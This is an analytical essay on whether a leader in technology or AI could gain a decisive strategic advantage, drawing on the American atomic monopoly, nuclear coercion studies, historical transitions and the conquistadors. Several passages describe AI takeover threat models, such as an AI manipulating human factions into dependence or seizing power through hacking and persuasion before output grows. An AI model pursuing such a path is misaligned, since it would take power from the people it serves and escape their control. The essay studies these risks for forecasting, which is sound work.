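The mathematician John von Neumann, a founder of game theory, put the case for attacking first more bluntly. *Life* magazine reported after his death in 1957 that he had said, "If you say today at five o'clock, I say why not one o'clock?" He thought that war with the Soviet Union was certain and would be far worse once it had the bomb.

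The argument for attacking early depends heavily on von Neumann's certainty that war would come. Suppose a war now would kill 10 million people and a later one 100 million. If the later war is certain, attacking now saves 90 million lives. If its probability is p, waiting leads to an average of 100p million deaths, so attacking now saves lives only if p is above 10%. This threshold is the early war's death toll divided by the later war's. No war came, which shows that von Neumann was wrong to be certain but does not show that the chance was below 10%. The calculation also assumes that deaths in a war a country starts are no worse than deaths in a war it only risks.

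### Why the United States refused

Truman and his advisers had moral objections to a surprise attack, which they thought the public would share, and they also doubted that it would work. NSC 68, an internal policy paper from April 1950, gave both reasons for rejecting preventive war. It argued that an atomic attack alone would not make the Soviet leaders surrender and that they would still be able to dominate most or all of Eurasia. The paper was written after the monopoly had ended, but the United States had more bombs by then than at any time during it.

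The Red Army was the main military obstacle. American planners expected it to overrun most of western Europe in a war, and the United States had demobilised most of its forces. A strike on Soviet cities would have risked a Soviet invasion of the allies whose recovery the United States was paying for. If Soviet troops had then occupied Paris and Brussels, the Americans would have had to bomb friendly cities or fight their way back across Europe.

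To keep its monopoly after defeating the Soviet Union, the United States would have had to stop the Soviets from rebuilding their laboratories, which would have meant inspecting or occupying the largest country in the world. It would have had to do the same to every other country with good physicists, including Britain, which decided in 1947 to build its own bomb.

### Could the United States have formed a singleton?

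In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom treats the American atomic monopoly as a case in which a state might have turned a technological lead into a singleton. As Dialogue Review retells his argument, the United States could have built up its arsenal, threatened the Soviet Union and, if necessary, destroyed its ability to make atomic weapons. It could also have bargained for a world government with a nuclear monopoly, and the Baruch Plan was a milder version of this. Bostrom thinks an AI might not show the restraint that the United States did.

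One member of the book's online reading group argued that the United States could have dominated the world by attacking Soviet cities with its first few bombs and quickly making more. Another answered that the Soviet Union had recovered from losing much of its territory, army and industry to Germany in 1941 and 1942. Losing a few cities, this member added, would probably have given Stalin, who had never cared much about casualties, a reason to take the rest of Europe.

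The numbers mostly support the second commenter. By November 1941 Germany held territory that had contained about 40% of the Soviet Union's population and produced 63% of its coal and 58% of its steel. The Soviet Union kept fighting and won, despite losing about 27 million people in the whole war, ten times the highest death toll that Harmon and colleagues expected from TROJAN. TROJAN also needed 133 bombs, while the United States had nine in 1946.

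But the comparison is imperfect. In 1941 the Soviet Union moved more than a thousand factories east, beyond the reach of German bombers, and it later received large amounts of American food, trucks and aviation fuel. In a war with the United States, it would not have had that aid, and American bombers could have kept returning as new bombs became available. Even if the Soviet Union could have survived 133 bombs, it might not have survived several hundred more over the next two years. The comparison is therefore a good argument that the United States could not have won quickly, but a weaker argument that it could not have won eventually.

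A narrower attack, aimed only at the Soviet bomb project, would have needed fewer bombs. But the Soviet government had put its reactors and laboratories in closed cities, and American intelligence did not know where most of them were. The United States probably could not have carried out Bostrom's first option in 1946 or 1948. The option would have been more plausible if the country had started mass-producing bombs and bombers in 1945 instead of sending most of its soldiers and many of its scientists home.

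In the same discussion, KatjaGrace thought it plausible that the United States, as a large fraction of the world, could have dominated by this route, but thought this would have been hard for any small group involved. The Manhattan Project illustrates her point, since it employed well over 100,000 people at its peak and its scientists could not have used the bomb without the government's aircraft, bases and soldiers. Another commenter added that keeping such domination would also have been very hard.

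### Do nuclear weapons make threats work?

Both of Bostrom's options involve threats, and a successful threat would have avoided most of the harm and expense of a war. Political scientists have tried to measure how often threats by nuclear states succeed. They distinguish deterrence, which discourages an opponent from doing something, from compellence, which makes an opponent do something it otherwise would not. World domination would require a lot of compellence.

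In *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail* (2013) and *Standoffs* (2017), a chapter of their book, Sechser and Fuhrmann studied 210 episodes between 1918 and 2001 in which a state demanded a change and threatened force. Some threats came from several states at once, so the data contain 242 pairs of challenger and target. The challenger had nuclear weapons in 49 of these pairs. A threat counted as successful only if the target met all the demands and the challenger did not have to use force.

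| Who made the threat | Share that succeeded |
|---|---|
| States with nuclear weapons | 20% |
| States without nuclear weapons | 32% |
| Nuclear states against targets without nuclear weapons | 16% |
| All other pairs | 33% |

Sechser and Fuhrmann then controlled for other factors, such as conventional military strength, the stakes and shows of force. The estimated chance of success was 29% for nuclear challengers and 41% for others, but the difference was not statistically significant. The result did not change when they measured the size of the arsenal or the challenger's advantage over its target, or when they counted partial concessions or threats that succeeded after fewer than 100 deaths. Nuclear states were also about as likely as others to make a show of force (78% of the time versus 74%), so the weapons do not seem to have made them much bolder.

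They explain the result in three ways. Most demands concern things such as territory or hostages, which a nuclear attack cannot seize and might destroy. The attacker would also face sanctions, lose allies and prompt other states to acquire nuclear weapons. And the state making the demand usually has less at stake than its target, so the target doubts that the state would accept these consequences. All three explanations apply to Eastern Europe after 1945, where the United States wanted free elections and Stalin wanted a belt of friendly states on the border from which Germany had invaded.

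Nuclear states had only ten successes, and Perkovich notes that three of them are the same event, the withdrawal of Serbian heavy weapons from around Sarajevo, counted once each for the United States, Britain and France. The data are also thin for the years of the American monopoly. The list of failed threats by nuclear states contains no American threat before 1964. A "monopoly" in the table means only that the target had no nuclear weapons, as when Britain told Argentina to leave the Falkland Islands in 1982.

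Matthew Kroenig came to the opposite conclusion in *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve* (2013), published in the same journal issue. He studied 52 pairs of nuclear-armed opponents in 20 crises and found that the side with more nuclear weapons was more likely to win. He argues that a state with a larger arsenal expects to suffer less in a nuclear war, so it can accept a higher risk of one, and the other side gives way first. The 52 pairs exclude the American monopoly because they only include opponents that both had nuclear weapons, but he reports that the relationship also holds in a sample of all states.

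Most of the dispute is about what counts as a success. Kroenig used an established database of international crises. Sechser and Fuhrmann object that about 85% of its cases contain no coercive threat. For example, the database counts the 1964 rescue of hostages in the Congo as an American victory and a Soviet defeat, although the United States demanded nothing from the Soviet Union. Studies using such data also often count the 1991 Gulf War as a success, although Iraq rejected the demand to leave Kuwait and the United States had to fight to remove the Iraqi army.

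In a blog debate about the two articles, Kroenig (2013) replied that the rival data set must be faulty, because some of its results imply that weak states are better at coercion than strong ones. In 10 of 29 statistical models, having nuclear weapons significantly reduced a challenger's chance of success. Good data could still produce this strange result if strong states demand more. If a strong state demands 90% of a disputed territory, a weak one demands 30%, and each succeeds half the time, the strong state gains three times as much on average. Sechser and Fuhrmann checked whether nuclear states make harder demands, and found that 51% of nuclear states' threats concerned territory or leadership, compared with 72% for other states. That helps their case, though it doesn't measure how much territory each state demanded.

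Neither study can easily count concessions that a weaker state makes before a crisis begins. Fanlo and Sukin (2023) argue in *The disadvantage of nuclear superiority* that a state with a much smaller arsenal usually gives way early unless its survival is at stake. The crises that still occur are therefore the ones in which the weaker side is most determined, and Fanlo and Sukin find that a large nuclear advantage does not help the stronger side in these. If this is right, the American monopoly may have won concessions that nobody recorded as such, though large ones are hard to find in Stalin's conduct between 1945 and 1949.

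Downes and Glaser (2024), in *Compelling with the Bomb*, object that both sides mostly count crises in which nuclear weapons played no part. They find only ten real nuclear threats to compel since 1945 and judge three plausible successes: against Japan in 1945, in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 and in the Soviet Union's border conflict with China in 1969. They expect a large nuclear advantage to help most when the threat comes as a surprise, because a target that already knows about the weapons will have considered them before deciding to resist.

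Japan is their main example of surprise, and the only one of the three successes in which one side had all the world's atomic bombs. The case was also unusual because the United States had destroyed two cities, Japan was already close to defeat, and the Soviet Union declared war on it the same week. After August 1945 every government knew about the bomb, and Stalin could take it into account when deciding how far to go in Eastern Europe and Berlin.

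## How far have first movers pulled ahead in past transitions?

The American atomic monopoly lasted four years, and Germany closed most of Britain's industrial lead within a few decades. Robin Hanson has argued from a much longer record that first movers gain a smaller advantage each time growth speeds up. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, argues almost the reverse from history. He thinks a lead of a year or two could be decisive if technology advances fast enough, and that small forces have conquered large empires with only moderate advantages.

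### Hanson's pattern

Hanson's *Economics Of The Singularity*, published in IEEE Spectrum, divides the past into eras, each with its own growth rate. It estimates that the human population doubled about every 250,000 years under hunting and gathering. The world economy doubled about every 900 years under farming and now doubles about every 15. Hanson expects another transition, probably through machine intelligence, after which the economy would double every week to month. That seems a little fast even on his own figures, because the two past speedups were about 250-fold and 60-fold, and a similar one would cut 15 years to between three weeks and three months.

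In *History of Transition Inequality* (June 2008), Hanson asked how much the groups that entered each era first had gained on everyone else. According to Hanson, early humans displaced others almost entirely. Everyone alive descends from populations that at times numbered a few thousand at most, and later waves of migrants from Africa almost completely replaced earlier ones. The first farmers gained less. In Europe, Africa and Bali, invading farmers supplied about 20% to 50% of the later population. The rest came from the previous inhabitants, who learned the new techniques fast enough to survive.

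The first movers in industry gained even less. Western Europeans made up about 18% of the world's people in 1500, and Hanson thought it unlikely that more than half of people today descend from them. He concluded that they had gained less than a factor of 2.5 in descendants.

| Era | Doubling time | Generations per doubling (at 25 years each) | First movers' gain, according to Hanson |
|---|---|---|---|
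| Hunting | 250,000 years | 10,000 | Almost complete displacement of others |
| Farming | 900 years | 36 | 20–50% of the later population |
| Industry | 15 years | 0.6 | Less than 2.5 times as many descendants, relative to others |

The last figure is slightly too low, since 50% is 2.8 times 18%. If Western Europe had 13% of the world's people in 1500, as Maddison estimated, the limit rises to 3.8.

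A more serious problem is that the three gains have different upper limits. A group that starts with 18% of humanity can increase its share at most 5.6 times, while the first farmers, if they were 1% of humanity, could have increased theirs a hundredfold. Part of the decline that Hanson found may therefore reflect the starting size of the groups that moved first, rather than a drop in the advantage of moving early.

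### Farmers and hunter-gatherers

Genetic evidence from Europe since 2008 suggests that local hunter-gatherers learned less from incoming farmers than Hanson thought. Tsoupas, Reyna-Blanco and colleagues (2025), in *Local increases in admixture with hunter-gatherers followed the initial expansion*, compared simulations of the spread of farming with the genomes of 67 prehistoric people. Migrants from Anatolia and the Aegean brought farming into central Europe, and their effective population was about five times that of the hunter-gatherers they met. The two groups had children together more often over time, but farming first spread mostly through migration.

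Other studies support the same conclusion. *Modeling the European Neolithic expansion suggests predominant within-group mating* (2025) cites earlier estimates that farming spread between 0% and about 40% faster because locals learned it. *Population genomics of post-glacial western Eurasia* (2024) finds large shifts from hunter-gatherer to farmer ancestry west of a line from the Black Sea to the Baltic. *A genomic Neolithic time transect of hunter-farmer admixture in central Poland* (2018) reports that farmers "largely replaced" hunter-gatherers in central and southern Europe, although some hunter-gatherers without farmer ancestry still lived alongside farmers around 4300 BCE.

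How much the first farmers gained depends on whom one counts as a farmer. *Bayesian estimation of partial population continuity using ancient DNA* (2018) estimates that farmers brought over 90% of the gene pool found in central Europe at the end of the transition, but that only about 25% came originally from Anatolia and the Near East. The farmers had picked up most of the rest from hunter-gatherers as they crossed Europe. Repeated small amounts of mixing can have this effect. A migrating population that takes in 5% local ancestry at each of 27 stops keeps only a quarter of its original ancestry, even though it replaces 95% of the local ancestry at every stop.

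Hanson's range of 20% to 50% is therefore reasonable for the original farmers' share of later ancestry, but much too low for the share that newcomers supplied in central Europe. The broad pattern of declining advantage holds either way, because farmers displaced hunter-gatherers far more thoroughly than industrial countries displaced farming ones. But if displacement was still the rule under farming, most of the decline came with industry instead of happening steadily, so there is only one case to extrapolate from.

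### Three explanations

Hanson's *Outside View of Singularity* gives three reasons why first movers' advantage might have shrunk. The first is that each doubling now takes fewer generations. Suppose a first mover stays ahead for one doubling time and has 1% more surviving children per generation than others. Its numbers relative to others grow by 43% over the 36 generations of a farming-era doubling, but by only 0.6% over the 0.6 generations of an industrial doubling.

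Hanson relied on this explanation less than on the other two, because it depends on how long a generation takes. AI could reverse it, since a program that copies itself every ten minutes could go through more than 4,000 generations in a month, and the number of copies could therefore change greatly within one doubling of the economy.

His second explanation is that people have become better at sharing information. When groups cannot learn from one another, a useful innovation spreads only if the group that has it displaces the others. Genes are the extreme case, whereas other groups can copy a spinning machine by using drawings and hiring mechanics.

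Third, groups that depend on one another find it harder to pull ahead at each other's expense. Hanson thought the group that pulled ahead in the Industrial Revolution was Western Europe as a whole. In his view, Britain started it but did not gain much on its neighbours, while Western Europe gained more on outsiders. Maddison's figures partly support him, since Britain's share of Western European output rose only from 23% in 1820 to 27% in 1870. But that share had been about 6% in 1500, so Britain did gain a lot on its neighbours, mostly before industry had spread far.

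Hanson predicted from these trends that the next transition would bring only moderate inequality, "nothing like a basement AI taking over the world". He called this an outside view, a forecast based on similar cases rather than the details of the present one. He also warned that people would find excuses for treating AI as an exception.

One commenter suggested two reasons AI might be an exception. First, farmers and factory owners found their methods hard to hide, but a company can keep its AI's code on its own servers and sell only the results. Second, workers displaced by industry could find other jobs, while AI might take over most of the economy. The first point challenges a central part of Hanson's case, because two of his three explanations depend on ideas and trade crossing between groups. It is far from settled, and forecasters still disagreed in 2025 about how fast laggards could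 copy a leader in AI.

### Descendants and power

Another commenter objected that inequality of power is what matters, and that counting descendants doesn't measure it. Hanson had already conceded that Western Europe gained more in output than in population. On Maddison's figures, Western Europe and the countries its emigrants dominated, such as the United States and Australia, went from about 18% of world output in 1500 to 54% in 1913. Their output rose from about 0.22 times that of the rest of the world to 1.2 times, a roughly fivefold increase in the ratio. By 1913, European states and their former colonies also ruled most of the world's land.

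The number of descendants is a particularly bad measure of what Europeans gained in places like India, where few of them settled. British officials could tax and govern hundreds of millions of people without displacing them. An AI company or its systems could likewise control people without replacing them, so a takeover could happen with only a small gain by Hanson's measure.

His third explanation holds up better against this objection. Europe's new power was divided among several states that traded with, copied and fought one another, and none could rule the rest. The first-moving region, rather than the first-moving country, came to dominate much of the world. The prospect of a local AI takeoff therefore depends largely on whether the leading company is more like Britain, which had several close followers, or Western Europe, which had no comparable rival outside it.

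### A lead measured in years

Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, asked how far ahead a leader would have to be to take over the world. Many people had told him that one project could not do so without producing more innovation than everyone else combined. He accepted Paul Christiano's prediction that AI would resemble the Industrial Revolution but move 10 to 100 times faster. He argued that one project might still gain a decisive strategic advantage, even though progress would be continuous and spread across many projects.

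He imagined wars between countries from different years. He suggested that Germany in 1939 could probably have beaten the entire world of 1910. The best warships of 1850 were obsolete by 1860, and fighter planes could shoot down planes thirty years older until they ran out of ammunition. He thought that several times in the last 300 years, the strongest state would have had at least a 90% chance of defeating the whole world of thirty years earlier. If a 30-year lead was enough then, a 3-year lead should be enough when progress is 10 times as fast, and a 0.3-year lead when it is 100 times as fast.

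The scaling is sound if the power of a lead depends on how many doublings it represents. A 30-year lead is two doublings when the economy doubles every 15 years, and so is a 3-year lead when it doubles every 18 months. Two doublings make an economy only four times as large, so Kokotajlo's imagined conquerors would have to win mainly through better weapons.

It is less clear whether a 30-year lead was enough. One reader replied that Germany's tanks would soon have run out of fuel, because European industry in 1910 could not have supplied enough. The same reader said the United States had a lead of about this size in Afghanistan and still suffered a political defeat. Another said the 30-year figure was based on large countries and could not apply to a billion-dollar AI project, which would need about 17 doublings to match the rest of the world. Kokotajlo agreed that the necessary lead depended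 on size. He thought the Estonia of 2020 could probably have conquered the world of 1920 but was less sure about the world of 1970.

He argued that nobody had kept such a lead in the industrial era because whole economies leak more information than companies do. Britain would have had to keep its machines secret for decades, while an AI project might need to keep its methods secret for only a year or two. He did not expect spying to become 10 to 100 times faster along with everything else. He also thought investors or a government would pay for the research, so the project would not have to sell its technology.

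Christiano disagreed about funding, arguing that a company that refuses to sell its products falls behind competitors that spend their revenue on more research and equipment. In an economy growing very quickly, even a rich backer would soon be poor compared with firms that had kept trading. He accepted that a major country might pull far enough ahead to win a war easily, and that this would take less time as growth accelerated.

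### Cars on a ramp

Kokotajlo found a different flaw himself. His *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, published in January 2021, says that he had confused a lead measured in ideas with a lead measured in time. (DSA stands for decisive strategic advantage.)

He explained the difference with two identical cars that accelerate up a ramp onto a highway, one three seconds behind the other. The distance between them grows as they speed up, but the second car reaches each point three seconds after the first. Similarly, if two projects keep all their ideas to themselves, the leader gets further ahead in ideas while its lead in time stays the same.

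In practice most ideas are public. Suppose the leading project discovers 10% of its new ideas itself and gets the other 90% from public research, which speeds up a rival equally. The leader's advantage in capability still grows slightly, but the time the rival needs to reach the leader's current level shrinks sharply.

Suppose a follower gains 100 ideas a year and the leader has 300 that the follower lacks, which puts the leader three years ahead. If public research speeds up so that the follower gains 1,000 ideas a year, the leader's 300 ideas give it a lead of less than four months. To stay three years ahead, the leader would need 3,000 secret ideas. Kokotajlo concluded that maintaining a 3-year lead through such a takeoff would be almost as hard as turning a 3-year lead into a 30-year one during the twentieth century.

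This undermines his original argument more than it first appears to, because it removes the benefit of speed. Faster progress shortens the lead a project needs, but also the lead that a given stock of secrets provides. When one reader asked whether the ability to take over might depend on the number of ideas instead of on time, Kokotajlo replied that it might, and that his model was crude.

He kept two of his premises: that a lead of 0.3 to 3 years would probably be decisive in a fast-moving world, and that leads of this length are fairly common in technology today. He also still thought secrecy would be easier to maintain than in past transitions, which made a decisive advantage more likely this time. He allowed that research might be concentrated in one place, and guessed that doing 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably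 be enough to give a single company a decisive advantage.

A simple calculation suggests that a constant 30% share would be too small to produce a 30-year lead. Suppose the stock of useful ideas doubles in step with the economy, the company hides everything it discovers, and everyone else shares the remaining 70%. Its rivals reach its present position once their stock has grown by a factor of 1/0.7, which takes about half a doubling time, or about 8 years at the industrial-era growth rate. A lead of two full doublings would require the company to do 75% of all research and hide the results.

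The guess could still be right if the company's secret ideas sped up its own research, so that its initial 30% share grew much larger. The outcome would then depend more on how strong this feedback is and how long the company can keep its secrets than on the share it started with.

### Cortés, Pizarro and Afonso

Kokotajlo also doubted that an actor needs to start with a large share of anything. In early 2020 he presented three conquests as evidence in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover*. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons, and the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlán, fell within about two years. Francisco Pizarro entered the even larger Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers. Between 1506 and 1513, Afonso de Albuquerque seized ports that controlled much of the Indian Ocean's trade, usually with about a thousand Portuguese troops.

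The conquistadors started with a minuscule fraction of their opponents' strength, fought among themselves and knew little about the places they invaded. Kokotajlo used them as a counterexample to an argument he had heard, that an AI would need almost godlike powers to take over. Its proponents reasoned that China is far more capable than any individual but cannot conquer the world, so an AI would have to be far more capable than China.

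Better technology was part of the explanation for the Spanish conquests, but Kokotajlo did not think it was enough. He doubted that 500 local warriors would have conquered Mexico if Cortés had given them his equipment, trained them and left. He thought the Spanish also had an advantage in strategy and diplomacy, because they had invaded unfamiliar societies before, while their opponents had never been invaded by Europeans. Both Cortés and Pizarro took an emperor hostage and gave orders through him.

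Readers questioned whether the technological advantage was modest. One cited a military historian who described Native American weapons and tactics as thousands of years behind those of Europe and Asia. Another noted that Portuguese ships could sail against the monsoon winds, while local fleets had to wait for the winds to change. Kokotajlo replied that many of Cortés's men swapped their steel armour for Aztec cloth armour, which was more comfortable and almost as good, and that the Aztecs nearly wiped out the Spaniards several times.

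### Disease

Matthew Barnett, another writer on AI, thought that Kokotajlo had missed the main cause. Europeans had some immunity to smallpox and other diseases that devastated the Americas. In Peru, smallpox killed the emperor and his heir around 1526 and set off the civil war that Pizarro found when he arrived. Barnett noted that Europeans did not conquer most of Africa, where people were immune to these diseases, until the late nineteenth century. He suggested that the right lesson for AI was the danger of engineered pandemics.

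Kokotajlo answered that even if disease had reduced the empires' strength by 90%, the Spanish would still have conquered opponents 1,000 times their size instead of 10,000. Barnett did not think strength would fall in proportion to population. A society that loses most of its people may also lose its leaders, harvests and ability to organise an army, so its strength could fall by much more. Both later cited lower death rates during the conquest itself, around 40% or 50%, which make complete collapse less likely.

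To test his view, Kokotajlo wrote down predictions and then read William Prescott's nineteenth-century history of the conquests. In *predictions questions about conquistadors* he reported that Cortés had ruled through the captive emperor for months before smallpox arrived, and that the disease killed his allies as well as his enemies. He judged that Cortés had at least a 10% chance of winning without smallpox. He concluded that horses had mattered more than armour or guns, and that small warships built on the lake around Tenochtitlán may have been essential. He also found that Pizarro had consulted Cortés beforehand, while the Incas knew nothing of what had happened in Mexico.

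He had added a warning to his original post that such conquests might require a time of chaos, but he withdrew it after reading three books on the subject. However, a 10% chance is a low bar, and he judged the outcome himself from old narratives that relied heavily on Spanish accounts. Afonso's conquests are better evidence that disease was not always necessary, but Afonso captured ports and did not overthrow a large empire.

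### Whose conquest was it?

Cortés relied heavily on local allies, which is a bigger problem for using his conquest as evidence that a tiny share of power is enough. The historian Matthew Restall writes in *The three greatest myths of the Fall of Tenochtitlán* (Oxford University Press, 2021) that Spaniards made up less than 1% of the attackers during the final siege. Most of the others were Nahuas, who spoke the same language as the Aztecs, and many had been subjects of the empire. After the defenders captured 68 Spaniards in one battle and executed them, tens of thousands of these allies went home. They returned in July, when the defenders were retreating.

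The archaeologist David Carballo makes a similar point in Oxford University Press' *Native conquistadors* (2021). The city-state of Tlaxcala had resisted the Aztecs for decades, and it gave Cortés tens of thousands of experienced warriors, food and a safe place to retreat to. Its leaders expected a new dominant power to collect tribute and otherwise leave them alone, as Mesoamerican empires usually did. They did not foresee Spain's more direct rule.

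Kokotajlo accepts that the allies were crucial and builds them into his theory. In *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, a talk from June 2020, he described conquest as diplomatic work, persuading people to obey. Each victory brings the conqueror new allies for the next battle, so he does not have to defeat everyone at once. An AI might advance in the same way, by advising one human faction against another until the first faction depended on it.

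Cortés's conquest of the Aztec Empire is a good reason not to treat everyone else as a single opponent, but it does not show that numbers were unimportant. At the siege of Tenochtitlan, his coalition had perhaps 80,000 to 200,000 warriors against 80,000 to 300,000 defenders. The Spanish were a tiny part of a coalition that made up a substantial share of the combined forces. The case shows that a small group can come to lead a large coalition when its opponent has many enemies and its partners misjudge what it wants.

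The speed of the conquest is also in dispute. Restall says that when Tenochtitlán surrendered, the thousand Spaniards present were far from controlling Mexico, and that campaigns in and around the former empire continued for another 26 years. A critic of Kokotajlo added that the Spanish overthrew two unpopular empires by relying on local allies, and at first controlled far less than later maps suggest. Kokotajlo replied that the important date is when the losers no longer have a realistic chance to expel the invaders, even if the worst consequences come a century later. That test is sensible, but by that test the conquest probably took longer than two years, because Tlaxcala and its neighbours could probably have expelled a thousand Spaniards in 1521 if they had united against them.

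Japan fared better, partly because it was better informed. Dutch traders warned its government before an American fleet arrived in 1853 to demand that it open its ports, and its ruler stayed well away from the visitors. Kokotajlo thinks this knowledge helped Japan modernise without being conquered, though he suspects its greater unity and America's more limited aims mattered more. An advantage seems to work best against people who have not had time to think about it, as with nuclear threats.

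### Why Kokotajlo distrusts GDP

In December 2020, Kokotajlo also cited the conquistadors in arguing against using world output to measure an AI takeoff. Christiano had proposed calling a takeoff slow if world output doubles over four years before it first doubles in a single year. Kokotajlo argued that what matters is when people lose most of their ability to prevent a disaster, which he calls the point of no return, and that this could come well before growth accelerates.

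An AI might become good enough at hacking, persuasion or weapons design to seize power while companies are still working out how to use it in factories and offices. Output rises only after businesses have bought new equipment and reorganised their work. It may even fall at first, as the economists Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt say can happen with technologies such as the steam engine and the computer.

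A takeover can also be sudden while economic output grows gradually. Kokotajlo imagined a government that trains a human-level AI so large that it costs $10,000 per hour of thought. The AI would be too expensive to transform the economy but might still be clever enough to outmanoeuvre its opponents.

His historical example is European expansion. By 1700 European states ruled much of the Americas and the Philippines and dominated the world's oceans, but world output did not begin to grow much faster until the nineteenth century. Their earlier shares of world output did not predict this expansion either. On Maddison's figures, Spain produced about 1.8% of world output in 1500 and Portugal about 0.25%.

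Christiano disagreed because he expected companies to bring AI products to market much faster than earlier technologies, so growth would accelerate before the point of no return. A reader of Kokotajlo's review defended output only as an upper bound on the share an AI would need. An AI that controlled more than half of the world's output could probably win by brute force, even if it were bad at persuasion and deception, so it is unlikely to need a larger share. Kokotajlo replied that he had no better single measure, but suggested listing the skills that could bring power and finding a measure for each.

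The upper bound is useful, but it assumes that the AI could turn its output into weapons before others reacted. The European example also supports Kokotajlo less firmly for Asia than for the Americas. He thinks it was fairly clear by 1700 that Westerners would dominate the world. But China, the Mughal empire in India and the Ottoman empire were all still major powers then, and Europeans did not subdue most of Asia and Africa until the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, much of it with steamships and factory-made guns.

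## What share would an AI leader need to outgrow everyone else?

If an AI that controls more than half of world output could probably win by brute force, it matters whether any country could reach that share. Tom Davidson of Forethought argues in *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) that one might, and that once it had half of world output, it could keep growing, without attacking anyone, until other countries' shares were negligible. Davidson calls his conclusions speculative and sets aside the possibility that other countries would use force to stop it.

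### How a fixed lead becomes a growing ratio

When all countries grow exponentially at the same rate, their relative sizes stay the same. Davidson expects that once AI can do both intellectual and physical work, growth will become superexponential, with each doubling taking less time than the last. A country could then use its output to build more computers and robots, which would act as extra workers and produce more output. He acknowledges that most economists do not expect AI to speed up growth much.

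His equation for a country's output is Y(t) = Y0/(1 − kY0t), where Y0 is its output at the start, t is time and k is a constant that is the same for every country. In this equation, a country's growth rate is k times its output, so larger economies grow faster. Each doubling takes half as long as the one before, and output becomes infinite when t reaches 1/(kY0). No real economy can have infinite output, so the equation can describe growth only until some physical limit slows it.

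Suppose two economies neither trade nor copy each other, and one is 50% larger. If the smaller one starts out growing at 3% a year, the larger one starts at 4.5%.

| Year | Smaller economy | Larger economy | Ratio | Larger economy's share of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 60% |
| 10 | 1.4 | 2.7 | 1.9 | 66% |
| 20 | 2.5 | 15 | 6 | 86% |
| 22 | 2.9 | 150 | 51 | 98% |

The smaller economy reaches every size about 11 years after the larger one, but the larger economy grows more in each successive 11-year period.

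Davidson gives a simpler example in a footnote. At a steady 3% growth rate, an economy that is 50% larger than another is about 14 years ahead. If output eventually doubles every two years, 14 years is seven doublings, so the leader becomes 128 times as large, with over 99% of the combined total. But it reaches this ratio only after its output has been doubling every two years for 14 years. In the table, the larger economy begins its first two-year doubling around year 18, when it is still less than four times as large as the smaller one. A 99% share therefore takes either a long period of fast growth or a short period of extremely fast growth. Davidson thinks that both computing and physical infrastructure might eventually double in weeks.

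### Why the threshold is half of world output

Without trade, the largest economy would outgrow all the others, whatever its share. But countries that trade with each other grow more like a single large economy. Davidson puts the American share of world output at about 25%. If all the other countries traded among themselves and left the United States out, they would form an economy three times as large and would outgrow it. They couldn't do this to a country with more than 50% of world output, because it would be larger than any group they could form.

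The United States might try to raise its share by bargaining with other countries one at a time. Davidson doubts this would work, because the US share would shrink if talks failed, leaving the country in a weak position to demand more than a proportionate part of the gains. He adds that trade has not given the United States a majority of world output in the past hundred years.

The 50% threshold assumes that everyone else combines and that everyone has the same k. If the others split into rival blocs, the leader only has to be larger than the largest bloc. If k differs, the side with the larger product of k and output grows faster, so a country whose technology gave it twice everyone else's k would need only a little over a third of world output. With 25% of world output, the United States would need a k more than three times everyone else's.

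A group of countries could also cross the threshold together. Davidson says the United States and its allies already have more than half of world output. His figures total 50.5%: 25% for the United States, 15% for the European Union, 4% for Japan, 3% for Britain, 2% for Canada and 1.5% for Australia. On these figures, the bloc would lose its majority without Canada. He omits some allies, such as South Korea, but including them would still leave a small margin.

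Members of a bloc would also have reason to worry that some of them would later outgrow the rest. Davidson imagines 100 people with equal shares of output. If 51 of them form a bloc and outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 could do the same to the remaining 25. He thinks a common ideology or binding commitments might hold a bloc together, and that a government could prevent such a split within one country. A reader of Forethought's newsletter was wary of contrasting the United States with "authoritarian countries", given some of the Trump administration's statements and actions. If allies share that doubt, ideology may not hold the bloc together.

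### The projection from Britain

Davidson thinks the United States could plausibly go from 25% of world output to over 50% by leading in AI. He cites Britain as a precedent, saying its share rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution. A 25% share cannot rise eightfold, so he instead multiplies the ratio of American output to the rest of the world's by eight. That takes the ratio from 1:3 to 8:3, or a share of about 72%. The same gain would take China from 1:4 to 8:4, or two-thirds of world output.

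His footnote gives Britain's share as 1% in 1500 and 8% in 1900, and refers to a "table 1". The figures match Angus Maddison's estimates in *World GDP, 20 Countries and Regional Totals, 0–1998 A.D.*, although Maddison gives no figure for 1900. Starting in 1500 is a problem because that is more than two centuries before the Industrial Revolution, and a later start changes the projection a great deal.

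| Start year | British share | Growth in Britain's ratio to the rest, to 1870 | Projected American share | Growth in the ratio, to 1913 | Projected American share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1500 | 1.1% | 8.7-fold | 74% | 7.9-fold | 72% |
| 1700 | 2.9% | 3.4-fold | 53% | 3.0-fold | 50% |
| 1820 | 5.2% | 1.8-fold | 38% | 1.6-fold | 35% |

Britain's ratio to the rest of the world grew 2.6-fold between 1500 and 1700, before the Industrial Revolution. Historians usually date the start of the Industrial Revolution to around 1760, between the last two rows. The early figures are also the least reliable, since Broadberry warns of guesswork for that period. With a 1760 start date, the British precedent would put the United States near the 50% threshold, and quite possibly below it.

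The starting share also depends on which prices are used. Maddison uses purchasing power parity, while the 25% figure for the United States is at market exchange rates. At purchasing power parity, the American share is only about 15%. An eightfold gain in the ratio of American output to the rest of the world's would raise that share to 59%, and a threefold gain would raise it to 35%.

None of this shows that an AI leader would fall short of half. AI might give one country a much larger advantage than steam and cotton machinery gave Britain, but an argument for that would have to rest on what AI can do, not on the British figures.

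### The cost of going it alone

Davidson's equation treats output as one quantity, but an economy needs thousands of different goods, and no country makes them all. The Dutch company ASML, for example, makes the machines that print the most advanced computer chips. If the United States suddenly stopped trading, it would have to rediscover much of what ASML knows before it could make more of those chips.

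He suggests that a sudden break in trade might cut everyone's output to a third of its previous level. If the US had produced more than half of the world's output before the break, it would still do so afterwards and could go on to outgrow the rest. It could also use the threat of a break to negotiate better terms of trade, or withdraw from trade gradually so that its output never fell.

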